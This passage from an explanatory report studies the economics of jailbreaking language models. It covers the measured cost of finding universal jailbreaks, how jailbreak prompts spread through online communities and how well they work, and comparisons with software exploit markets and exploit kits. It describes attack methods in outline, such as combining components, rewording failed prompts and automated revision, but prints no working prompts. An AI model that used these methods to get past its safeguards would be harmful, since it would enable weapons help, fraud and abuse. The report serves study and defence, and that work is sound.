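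The team assembled its attacks from 67 components, most of which it had adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 candidates, and an experienced tester built 500 more by hand. The test set contained 360 harmful requests, split equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A candidate counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains.

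Testing every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. The team then tested the remaining candidates on 24 more requests, and used the full set only for those that passed again.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
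|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the models is too large for any reasonable objection to the method to explain away. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. But a newer release is not always harder to break. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

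The exact dollar figures are much less solid than the ranking. For Grok 4.5 and cyberattacks, FAR.AI has published or calculated three:

- $24 is the average from the announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An average of this kind divides the team's spending by the number of jailbreaks found, so near-duplicates bring it down.
- $206 is the estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, tests candidates in turn, and screens them cheaply first.
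- $954 is the estimate for an attacker who skips the screening.

The announcement also overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of that model for biological threats, even with expert help.

Grading errors probably make the weak models look slightly too strong. Three automated graders scored each answer, and a human check of a sample of 600 found that they had missed almost a quarter of the real successes but had wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, so a jailbreak that produces detailed but wrong instructions would still count as a success, though it would be worth less to an attacker.

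The $14,000 is a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak by random search. The team found none in 1,000 random tries, but up to about three candidates in a thousand might still work. It therefore calculated how much an attacker would have to spend if such a jailbreak existed and was just rare enough to have been missed. The estimate also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) included some of these in a test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but some of the adaptive ones succeeded.

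Strong safeguards are expensive to build. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million. A developer can spread this cost over all its users, much as an attacker spreads the cost F over targets.

The break-even calculation is less reassuring for weapons than for fraud. An attacker who wants to kill people may need only one success and doesn't care whether the attack makes money. A cost of $14,000 could deter a lone amateur, but a well-funded group could pay it.

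### Expert hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares the working time needed to attack two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

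The expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier model, and seven hours to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. The 40-fold increase therefore partly reflects the difference between reusing somebody else's discovery and making a new one. The later model's safeguards were still a real improvement, because they forced the attacker to do the slower work.

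This protection doesn't cover everything a model might do. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the institute puts the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute adds that a developer can't patch a jailbreak on a copy that somebody else runs. N in the formula then has no limit, so even an expensive template will eventually pay for itself if the copies stay in use.

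More recently, the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported in 2026. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for the same model. The safeguards may have differed between the two tests, so the results do not necessarily conflict. But six hours of expert time at an assumed $200 an hour costs $1,200, which suggests that a skilled person can sometimes cheaply find what a random search misses. Expert time is also an incomplete measure of cost, because a program can do some of the expert's work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that finds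 universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

Attack costs in dollars or hours are not yet available for the newest models, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives attack success rates, which correspond to p. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

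### What a "cost to break" leaves out

A figure such as $58 or seven hours measures what the first person spends to find a jailbreak. Someone who receives a copy may spend nothing to break a model that cost the finder $14,000. For the recipient, F is zero, so the condition for making money is pv > a. In the original example, the finder needs about 6,700 targets to break even, while a friend with a copy expects to profit from the first one.

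Comparing the cost of an attack with the value of a single theft is misleading if the attack can be reused. The news site gentic.news describes a benchmark called ACE, which estimates the dollar cost of exploiting an AI agent. The article suggests that a cost of $10.21 might deter someone from stealing data worth $5. That is true if the attacker has to start again for every victim. If the same attack works on 100 agents, discovery costs about 10 cents per agent, and stealing $5 worth of data from each is very profitable.

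Even the first person to find an attack rarely does all the work behind it. FAR.AI's estimates assume an attacker who already has the organisation's toolkit, which draws on methods that others published over years. Using such knowledge, the expert put together one set of 500 combinations for all the models, without tailoring it to any of them. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the set were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random combinations. Someone who learned only which components to combine would not have a finished template, but would need far fewer tries to get one.

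According to the announcement, its figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. They also leave out the risk of getting caught. An attacker who tries hundreds of candidates may attract the developer's attention and lose the account. Someone given a copy of a working attack can succeed in a few tries, so sharing spares them that risk as well as saving them money.

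But sharing also tends to make developers fix the flaw sooner. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have already patched against the exact texts that circulated widely. In the earlier example, an attacker who kept the template secret for thirty days would make $35,000. If the template became public at once and the developer blocked it after five days, the finder would lose $2,500, although everyone who copied it could still have made money before the fix.

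The value of a fix depends on how much attackers must spend to replace the blocked template. If a developer blocks every template within a week but a new one costs $58, an attacker can keep going for $58 a week. If a new one costs $10,000, most criminals would be unable to afford to continue. A fix that blocks only the template's exact text can add little to an attacker's costs, because adapting the old template may cost much less than creating the original did.

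## Communities that share jailbreaks for free

Many people who find a jailbreak publish it, which helps imitators but also gives the developer a working example to block. Whether attackers or developers gain more depends largely on how far the jailbreak spreads before it stops working.

### The first year of sharing

The most detailed study of this sharing is *Do Anything Now* (2023). Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts, or texts written for a language model, that people had posted from December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, to December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of them (9%) as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the labels that users had given their own posts. Three people then independently classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost every time.

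The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of these posted only one. Another 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Shen and colleagues conclude that most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs and that their prompts were unreliable. Commenters often discussed whether a prompt worked at all.

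*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a website where people uploaded jailbreak prompts, which the site vetted briefly and users voted up or down. Users could change their votes later, and the most popular prompts appeared at the top. A newcomer could therefore get a template and a rough idea of its quality for free. Fortune (2023) reported that the site's founder also had a newsletter with several thousand readers, and that the people experimenting with jailbreaks included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors.

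Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", but these are groups of similar texts, not people. The team scored the similarity of prompts by how many single-character changes would turn one into another, and linked those that scored above 0.5, where 1 means identical. An algorithm then grouped prompts that had many links to one another. Because this method compares spelling, a thoroughly reworded prompt could end up in a different group from the original.

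About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. The prompts in a typical small group came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days, while those in a typical large group came from 24 accounts and circulated for 208 days across seven of the sources.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, however, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest that these prompts spread slowly because the people sharing them there for free asked one another not to post them publicly, to avoid detection and keep the jailbreaks working.

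### How well the shared prompts worked

Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest groups. They paired each jailbreak with 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 uses that OpenAI prohibited at the time, and ran each pair five times, for a total of 107,250 tests. A test counted as a success only if the model answered the question. The six models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, which newer models have long since replaced.

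The jailbreaks succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-3.5, but the model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. Many of the prohibited uses were fairly mild, such as legal advice and political campaigning, and the model often helped with them anyway. The jailbreaks made more difference where the model normally refused, raising the success rate from 5% to 52% for questions about illegal activity. Five jailbreaks worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

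A jailbreak's popularity was a poor indicator of how well it worked. In tests, 129 prompts from the smaller groups succeeded almost as often as the popular ones, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The team then repeated the tests on two later versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Jailbreaks from the largest groups | Jailbreaks from smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
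| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 64% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 61% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 16% |

Sharing had little visible effect on how well the jailbreaks worked between March and June, but most of them failed on the November version. By then, a user who added a popular jailbreak was much less likely to get an answer than one who simply asked the question. The November version refused even a simple sum when the team attached one of the failed jailbreaks to it. OpenAI had probably found a way to recognise the jailbreaks, whatever question came with them.

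The update stopped most people who pasted in an old jailbreak, but it was easy to get around by rewording one. When the team used software to reword the jailbreaks, it usually needed fewer than ten attempts to do better than the original text. The success rate of the most effective jailbreak rose from 48% to as much as 86%. Three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

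### What people without expertise can do

Copying a jailbreak takes no skill, but a copy eventually stops working. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people could write their own. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT, half of whom rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten. Each participant worked alone, with unlimited attempts, to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story.

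Most novices began by simply asking for the story, which never worked. Many of them later succeeded, sometimes with approaches the researchers had not seen online. The self-described experts got detailed answers more often and were more likely to find several jailbreaks, whereas some novices failed completely. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference.

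Much of the experts' advantage may have come from what others had shared. Forty-one of them imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same keywords. Public examples can therefore save people effort even after the exact texts stop working, because readers learn which approaches to try.

These results are weak evidence of what a novice could do today. The task was a single, fairly mild request to a model that was easy to jailbreak, whereas even experts needed hours to jailbreak the well-defended models in the previous section. As safeguards improve, fewer people can write their own jailbreaks, so the rest depend more on those who publish theirs.

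### Why people give jailbreaks away

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking. The interviewees included researchers at Microsoft and Google and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Most of them attacked language models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. A single attack usually took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon, so sharing one meant giving away little work.

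They also got something in return for publishing. Many mentioned the social credit, and one had written a post about ChatGPT that about 100,000 people saw. Another hoped for a job offer. A participant with a background in improvised comedy saw publishing and seeing how people responded as part of the game. People built on one another's published prompts and were careful to credit whoever had the idea, much as academics do.

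Others had a more serious purpose. One participant wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Another wanted developers to know about attacks they could not yet prevent, so they would not build products that relied on preventing them.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but they acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes in an interview. They also chose interviewees who shared their work openly, which someone planning a fraud has less reason to do.

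A later survey suggests that harmless motives are common among ordinary users too. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. Just over a quarter had deliberately tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. Their reasons were entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits, and wanting specific information, each given about equally often. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. The survey counted any attempt to get round a refusal, however simple, so most of these people had probably never used an attack template. But it shows that free jailbreaks have a large potential audience, most of which is not criminal.

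The best-known publisher of jailbreaks, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, objects to the restrictions that jailbreaks bypass. In the episode description for *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, the hosts report Pliny's view that safeguards are "security theater". They write that Pliny thinks restricting one company's model achieves little when openly available models are not far behind, and that the real work of safety is preventing harm in the physical world. Pliny also refused to enter an Anthropic jailbreaking contest with a $30,000 reward because the company would not publish the resulting data. According to a summary by the podcast network TWiT, Pliny believes that publishing jailbreaks helps users by showing them how AI systems really behave. Pliny does not publish every jailbreak, and withheld one in July 2026.

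The argument about open models is weaker when those models are less capable. If only a restricted model can help with a particular cyberattack, its safeguards matter until an open model catches up, even if that takes only a few months. Pliny's point about transparency is stronger, because a company that buys an AI agent can't easily check the developer's claims if outsiders aren't allowed to publish failures.

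People who share jailbreaks for free still care about their reputation. *Blind Compliance* (2026), an academic paper about one widely shared jailbreak, names the jailbreak's creator because he publicly takes credit for it and calls his work research.

Some people share jailbreaks to help others do harm. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined two online communities where people discuss making sexual images of real people without their consent. On 4chan, members shared free resources, including jailbroken general-purpose models, and many taught others how to use them. On Reddit, most people who shared resources were promoting tools, often commercial ones. The study covers only one kind of abuse, and communities of fraudsters or hackers may differ, but it shows that people who give jailbreaks away aren't necessarily hobbyists or critics of the industry.

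### What people shared in 2025 and 2026

For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues searched public, English-language sources between January and May 2025 and found 198 distinct prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub, and 8% from security forums. In late 2023, an earlier team found most jailbreaks on websites devoted to prompts, but the two teams searched different places, so part of the difference may not reflect a change in people's habits.

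The team rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested the new versions on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2% of the tests clearly succeeded. The models refused outright in 53% and gave a partial or ambiguous answer in 45%. The success rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The 2% figure is the share of all tests that succeeded. The share of shared jailbreaks that worked could be higher, partly because some of the rewriting may have ruined prompts that worked in their original form. A prompt that succeeded in only one of its 71 versions would still be useful to an attacker who found that version. The paper also gives success rates of 11% for prompts it classed as low risk and 17% for those it classed as moderate risk. A rewritten prompt seems to count as successful in these rates if it got past at least one of the nine models, though the paper doesn't say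 so.

Another problem is that the test set probably still contained near-duplicates, so widely copied prompts would have counted more than once. The team says that it removed near-duplicates, cutting 312 prompts to 198, and that it ran 199,368 tests, including repeats after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly the number of tests needed to run all 312 prompts once in 71 versions on nine models.

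The FAR.AI tests described in the previous section provide better evidence about newer models. Attacks built mostly from public material produced universal jailbreaks for some leading models but not for others, so by mid-2026 the value of public knowledge depended heavily on which model an attacker wanted to use. Even the strongest models were still vulnerable to newly discovered attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) noted how quickly someone had bypassed Fable 5's restrictions on cyberattacks.

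Most other recent information comes from online security companies, which benefit when threats look serious. One of them, Bitsight, monitored jailbreak activity from July 2025 to July 2026. It found jailbreaks on forums, GitHub and Telegram, as well as in private messages and conversations that resembled a marketplace. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens says that much of the early material was unverified and often did not work. Some of it is still around, including a free ChatGPT jailbreak first advertised in 2023.

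Stevens also reports that some people have moved from sharing single texts to sharing repeatable procedures that try a request on several models and retry when it fails. These procedures are closer to the attack-generating programs described in the first section than to templates. Stevens gives no counts, so it is unclear how many people work this way.

Other security companies report similar activity:

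- ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes underground discussions of alleged jailbreaks for several models, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An allegation on a criminal forum is weak evidence that a jailbreak exists.
- BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) analysed more than 7,400 underground posts about AI. The Russian company found threads devoted to AI-powered attacks on at least seven forums, whereas before 2025 it had seen only isolated posts. These figures cover all uses of AI, so they don't show how many people were sharing jailbreaks.
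- Flashpoint believes that much of the activity has moved out of sight, because attackers now run modified or jailbroken models on their own computers and have less need of public forums.
- Sophos found forum users asking one another for quite basic help with AI tools.

The last two observations can both be true if a skilled minority has left the forums and beginners remain. Anyone judging by public posts would then increasingly underestimate what the best attackers can do. Gasmi and colleagues also suspect that people keep the most powerful jailbreaks private. They infer this from finding no high-risk prompts in their collection, but they rated risk on their own scale, which depends partly on how much attention a prompt gets.

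There is much less evidence that people freely share templates for indirect injections, which attack agents through material they read. On one prompt-sharing website Shen and colleagues examined, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, which mostly just answered questions. Stevens warns about attacks on coding agents, but the main example is a demonstration by security researchers. A jailbreak is easier to share than an indirect injection because anyone can try it in their own chat window, while an injection may need details about a particular victim's agent.

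### What the hosting platforms can do

Shen and colleagues reported their findings to FlowGPT, a general prompt-sharing website that had hosted 405 of the jailbreaks. FlowGPT's security team was still investigating when Shen and colleagues wrote their paper. The website where users voted on jailbreaks closed in 2024, but by then people were sharing jailbreaks in many other places.

A platform can make jailbreaks harder for casual users to find, but it can't remove copies posted elsewhere. The prompts in a typical large group had spread to seven sources, so if one source had removed them, six would still have had them. Communities can also move. The 4chan group studied in *It Takes a Forum* switched to another part of the site in November, and the researchers lost track of it because their archive did not cover the new location. Developers who watch a community for new attacks could lose track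 of it in the same way if a public platform removed it.

### Who gains more from open sharing

Developers learn from public jailbreaks. Inie and colleagues report that a few enthusiasts' collections became a resource for model developers, and that even a professional team of testers drew on Twitter posts. The sudden failure of old jailbreaks in November 2023 suggests that OpenAI had studied them, although the company did not say what it had changed.

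The effect on attackers can be estimated roughly. Suppose that everyone who has a template attacks the same number of new targets each day. The total number of attacks is then proportional to the number of attackers multiplied by the days until the fix. Publishing a template that one attacker would otherwise have kept secret reduces the total only if:

attackers after publication × days until a public template is fixed < days until a secret one is fixed

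In the previous section's example, the developer blocked a public template after five days and a secret one after thirty. Publishing the template would reduce the number of attacks only if fewer than six attackers used it. Popular jailbreaks reach far more than six people, but most of those who try one may be curious rather than planning an attack.

If the finder is a hobbyist who would never have attacked anyone, keeping the jailbreak secret causes no attacks until somebody else discovers it, so publication has to be justified by the attacks it prevents later. It might prevent many if developers learn to stop a whole family of attacks. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the November update also defeated most of the less popular jailbreaks, which suggests that it protected against more than a few famous texts. However, it often failed against reworded versions. Yu and colleagues built a program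 that used a language model to revise 766 prompts that had failed, and it got 729 of them to work. Attackers can learn from public examples too, and the tools for adapting old jailbreaks have become cheaper and better since then.

A finder can also give the developer the same example privately, without helping imitators, but the developer may not respond. Shen and colleagues informed four of the organisations whose models they had tested, and only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper.

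## What markets for software exploits show

People have also sold exploits against ordinary software for decades. Researchers have recorded what these exploits cost, how long they stay useful, and how often two people find the same flaw. These records help check guesses like the ones in the earlier example, that a secret template lasts thirty days and a public one lasts five.

Buyers and sellers distinguish two kinds of exploit. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no fix yet. An n-day exploit uses a flaw that the developer has already fixed, so it works only on computers whose owners haven't installed the fix.

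### Three kinds of buyer

A software developer may pay a bug bounty, a reward for an outsider who privately reports a flaw in its software. The developer is paying for information it can use to fix the flaw, so the finder can realistically collect only once. Some security companies buy flaws on similar terms and pass them on to the developer. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) lists a $500 reward from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and payments of $2,000 to $10,000 from two such companies.

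A broker looks for a buyer who wants to use the flaw, often a government agency trying to get into someone's computer. The buyer pays for an exploit that is reliable and also secret, since fixing the flaw would make the exploit useless. One broker told Miller that a significant, reliable exploit was worth $125,000, and a government official said that some people paid $200,000 to $250,000. Ten years later, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) mentioned Zerodium, a company that advertised multi-million-dollar payments for flaws in software such as Apple's iOS.

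Buyers in criminal markets want to make money from many victims. They often settle for an n-day exploit, since many computers lack the latest fixes. They rarely need to be the only owner, so a seller can sell the same exploit several times.

### The seller's problem

Miller, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, tried to sell two zero-day exploits legally. The first used a flaw that Miller found in a common Linux program in the summer of 2005. A dispute with the agency over whether the flaw was classified delayed the sale until July 2006. A friend with government contacts then offered the exploit to several agencies in return for 10% of the sale price. One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that Miller suspected the price was too low.

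The buyer's one condition was that the exploit work on a particular version of Linux. It didn't yet, so Miller gave it to the buyer to adapt before receiving any money. After two weeks with no decision, Miller posted a hash of the exploit, a short code computed from the file, on a public mailing list. The hash didn't reveal the file's contents, but Miller could have used it later to prove who had the exploit first. Miller then accepted $50,000 on the understanding that the buyer would pay whether or not the exploit worked on its system.

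The second sale failed. An acquaintance found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint on 20 January 2007 and asked Miller to help sell it. Miller guessed that it was worth $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company, but offers came in as low as $5,000. They had settled on $12,000 from a security company when Miller learned that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on 13 February, 24 days after its discovery, leaving the exploit almost worthless.

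Both sales ran into the same difficulty. A buyer can't judge an exploit without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay once they have seen it. The seller may have rigged a demonstration on their own computer, and a demonstration on the buyer's computer lets the buyer record how the exploit works. Even a description can reveal too much. A buyer who hears that a program has a flaw that can be exploited without a password can search just the small part of the program that runs before anyone logs in.

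The buyer also takes a risk, because the seller still knows the exploit after selling it. A buyer who pays extra to be the only owner has to trust the seller not to sell it again. A neutral third party could hold the money and test the exploit, but Miller knew of none that did this for exploits in general. In the sale that succeeded, Miller's personal contacts partly filled that role.

A seller has to act quickly, because somebody else may report the flaw at any time. One broker told Miller that sales to the best-paying buyers usually took one to two months and sometimes more than four. Companies that bought flaws for a few thousand dollars offered a quick and fairly safe sale, which helps explain why many finders accepted much lower prices.

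### How a criminal market builds trust

Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a criminal market that seems to work rather well, even though buyers can't sue a seller who cheats them. The market is a Russian-language forum, which Allodi gives the pseudonym RuMarket. Its administrators check the background of anyone who wants to join, and Allodi spent about six months building up a credible identity on related forums before getting in. Members can read old discussions, so the study covers July 2010 to April 2017.

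The forum provides some of what Miller lacked. Its administrators punish cheats, and they blocked a seller who wanted $3,000 for an exploit that was about to become public. Most sellers use the forum's escrow service, which holds the buyer's money until the deal is complete.

Buyers can also judge n-day exploits more easily before buying them. Each publicly known flaw has a number in a shared catalogue, which a seller can quote without revealing the exploit. The buyer can then look up which programs the flaw affects and what an attacker could do with it. In a small sample of advertisements, Allodi found signs of a sale for five of the nine that gave catalogue numbers but only one of the five that described the exploit vaguely. The single advertisement for a zero-day showed no sign of a sale.

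For the main analysis, Allodi searched for catalogue numbers, read about 3,000 posts, and excluded sellers whom the forum had banned or members had reported as cheats. This left 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software. Exploits sold on their own mostly cost between $150 and $8,000 each, with a median of about $2,000. A few Java exploits sold in a bundle worked out at $25 each.

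At the time, most of Google's rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser were $1,000 or less. The two prices are closer than they look, because a bounty pays for a new flaw, while RuMarket's sellers mostly wrote working attacks for flaws that were already public. But a bounty pays only once, while a seller who finds ten buyers at $2,000 each earns $20,000. Allodi points out that this could keep sellers in the criminal market even if a bounty matches the price of a single copy.

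New exploits arrived slowly, with half appearing more than 175 days after the previous one for the same company's software. This fits the finding in an earlier section that mass attackers keep using old exploits while enough computers remain vulnerable.

Allodi also compared the market with records from the security company Symantec to see which exploits criminals had later used on a large scale. Of 78 exploits that had been on the market for at least a year, 66 appeared in these records. According to Allodi's statistical model, an exploit whose advertisement drew twice as many replies had roughly twice the odds of being used in large-scale attacks, and one that sold at twice the price had roughly half the odds.

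This is only a correlation, since a good exploit may attract both discussion and attackers without the discussion causing the attacks. The estimates also depend heavily on the 12 exploits that Symantec had not seen in large-scale use. Still, price has the effect that the break-even formula predicts.

### Renting an attack

Some RuMarket sellers rented out exploit kits. A kit is a program on a web server that checks each visitor's browser and runs whichever exploit suits that browser. If the exploit works, the kit installs a program the customer has chosen. The kit therefore has a fixed part and a blank that the customer fills, much like an attack template. The customer also brings the visitors, but doesn't have to know anything about the flaws that the exploits use.

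*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes how this business developed. Kit makers first sold their kits for a flat fee. One kit, Phoenix, cost $400 in 2009, and later versions started at $2,200. The makers of another, Blackhole, then began renting out servers with the kit already installed, for $50 an hour or up to $500 a month, and kept the exploits up to date as part of the service. Other businesses sold finished infections, so the customer only had to provide the program to install.

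A few exploit kits supplied many criminals. Grier and colleagues examined 77,000 malicious web addresses and found that one kit, Blackhole, accounted for 29% of them. Together, the kits spread at least 32 families of malicious software, including programs that stole passwords, sent spam and sold fake virus protection.

On RuMarket, renting a kit for three weeks cost $694 on average and included about seven exploits, or roughly $100 each. An exploit sold on its own cost about 20 times as much, but the buyer could keep it, whereas renting a kit for a year would cost about $12,000. The kit was the better deal for a short campaign, or for someone who couldn't have set up an attack without it.

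Neither study measured the cost per attack, but the formula from earlier gives a rough idea. Suppose a criminal rents Blackhole for $500 and sends it 100,000 visitors in a month. Grier and colleagues report that one service bought visitors for at most $3 per thousand, and that Blackhole infected 9–14% of them. With a 10% success rate, the cost of each infected computer is:

($500 ÷ 100,000 + $0.003) ÷ 0.10 = $0.08

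If a criminal bought a single exploit for $2,000 instead of the kit and had the same success rate, each infection would cost 23 cents. It would probably cost more, because a single exploit works on fewer browsers and the criminal would still need a server to run it on. The kit saves small operators more per infection. With only 10,000 visitors, each infection costs 53 cents with the kit and about $2 with the single exploit.

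Blocking web domains made the business harder but didn't stop it. Half of the domains that delivered the exploits lasted two and a half hours or less, but criminals who broke into a popular website could send thousands of its visitors to one in that time. They could also move the same kit to a new domain, where its exploits still worked.

### Most flaws are hardly ever attacked

If a few kits supply many criminals, the vulnerabilities those kits exploit will account for a large share of all attacks. Allodi cites several earlier studies that found attacks heavily concentrated on a few vulnerabilities. In one data set, 90% of the attacks targeted the top 10% of vulnerabilities.

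Fixing a tenth of these flaws at random would therefore prevent about a tenth of the attacks, while fixing the most attacked tenth would prevent nine tenths, at least until attackers switched to other flaws. RuMarket's slow supply of new exploits suggests that switching was fairly expensive in the 2010s.

Severity scores alone are a poor guide to which flaws attackers will choose, but they were informative for flaws whose exploits were already on sale on RuMarket. Criminals later made large-scale use of 93% of the exploits for flaws rated critical, compared with 62% of the other exploits. Knowing that an exploit is for sale, and how much buyers talk about it, can therefore help a developer decide what to fix first.

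These figures describe mass attacks that security software recognised, so they may miss a government's use of a zero-day against a dozen people.

### How long a secret lasts

Whether the owner of a secret exploit can keep using it depends partly on how soon someone else finds the same flaw, an event called rediscovery. Two well-known studies published in 2017 give quite different estimates of rediscovery.

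*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, used the private records of an organisation code-named BUSBY. The records covered more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, and the public still didn't know about more than half of them. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after someone first found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a flaw reliably predicted how long it would stay secret, although there may have been too few cases to tell.

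In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. Over 90 days the figure was 0.9%, and over 14 years it was 40%. The annual rate may understate the risk for a newly found flaw. If a quarter of exploits last less than 18 months and the rate is steady, about 17% should become public in the first year. Ablon and Bogart also observed that exploits that became public often did so early, so an old exploit that is still secret may be more likely to stay secret than a new one.

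Herr and colleagues counted how many of the serious flaws reported to the developers of four widely used programs had come from more than one finder.

| Software | Flaws examined | Found by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

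For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports came within a month of the first.

The studies' results probably differ largely because they compared different groups of people. Herr and colleagues mostly compared people who were all looking for flaws to report, often with similar tools and sometimes for the same bounty. Ablon and Bogart compared a private group with everyone who published. They suggest that people who build exploits in private look for different flaws and use different methods, such as reading code by hand instead of running automatic tests. The difficulty of finding a flaw may also matter. Herr and colleagues cite figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, showing that more than one person found 17% of the most severe flaws, compared with 26–28% of those in the next two severity categories.

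Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could count a second finder only until the developer released a fix, because few people report a flaw that is already public. The other study would not have counted a rival who found one of BUSBY's flaws and also kept it secret. But Herr and colleagues may have counted some reports that were not independent, since finders watch one another's work and look in the same places.

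At the RAND rate, a seller who takes 90 days to sell a $50,000 exploit loses about $400 to rediscovery on average. For Android, a second finder reported 13.9% of flaws within a month of the first. If each of those reports led to a fix before the sale, the expected loss would be about $7,000 in the first month alone. What happened to Miller's PowerPoint sale would be rare at the RAND rate but unsurprising at the Android rate.

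Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, compared with 6.9 years for the whole collection. Ablon and Bogart take this as a reason for buyers to develop their own exploits. The exclusivity problem that Miller described may partly explain the difference, because some sellers may have sold the same exploit to others. The purchased exploits may also have relied on flaws that were easier to find.

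A criminal can't count on seven years either. BUSBY's collection was valuable because it was secret, and each attack gives the victim a chance to notice the exploit. Someone who uses an exploit against thousands of people will probably lose it much sooner, even if nobody finds the flaw independently.

### What a fix does to the price

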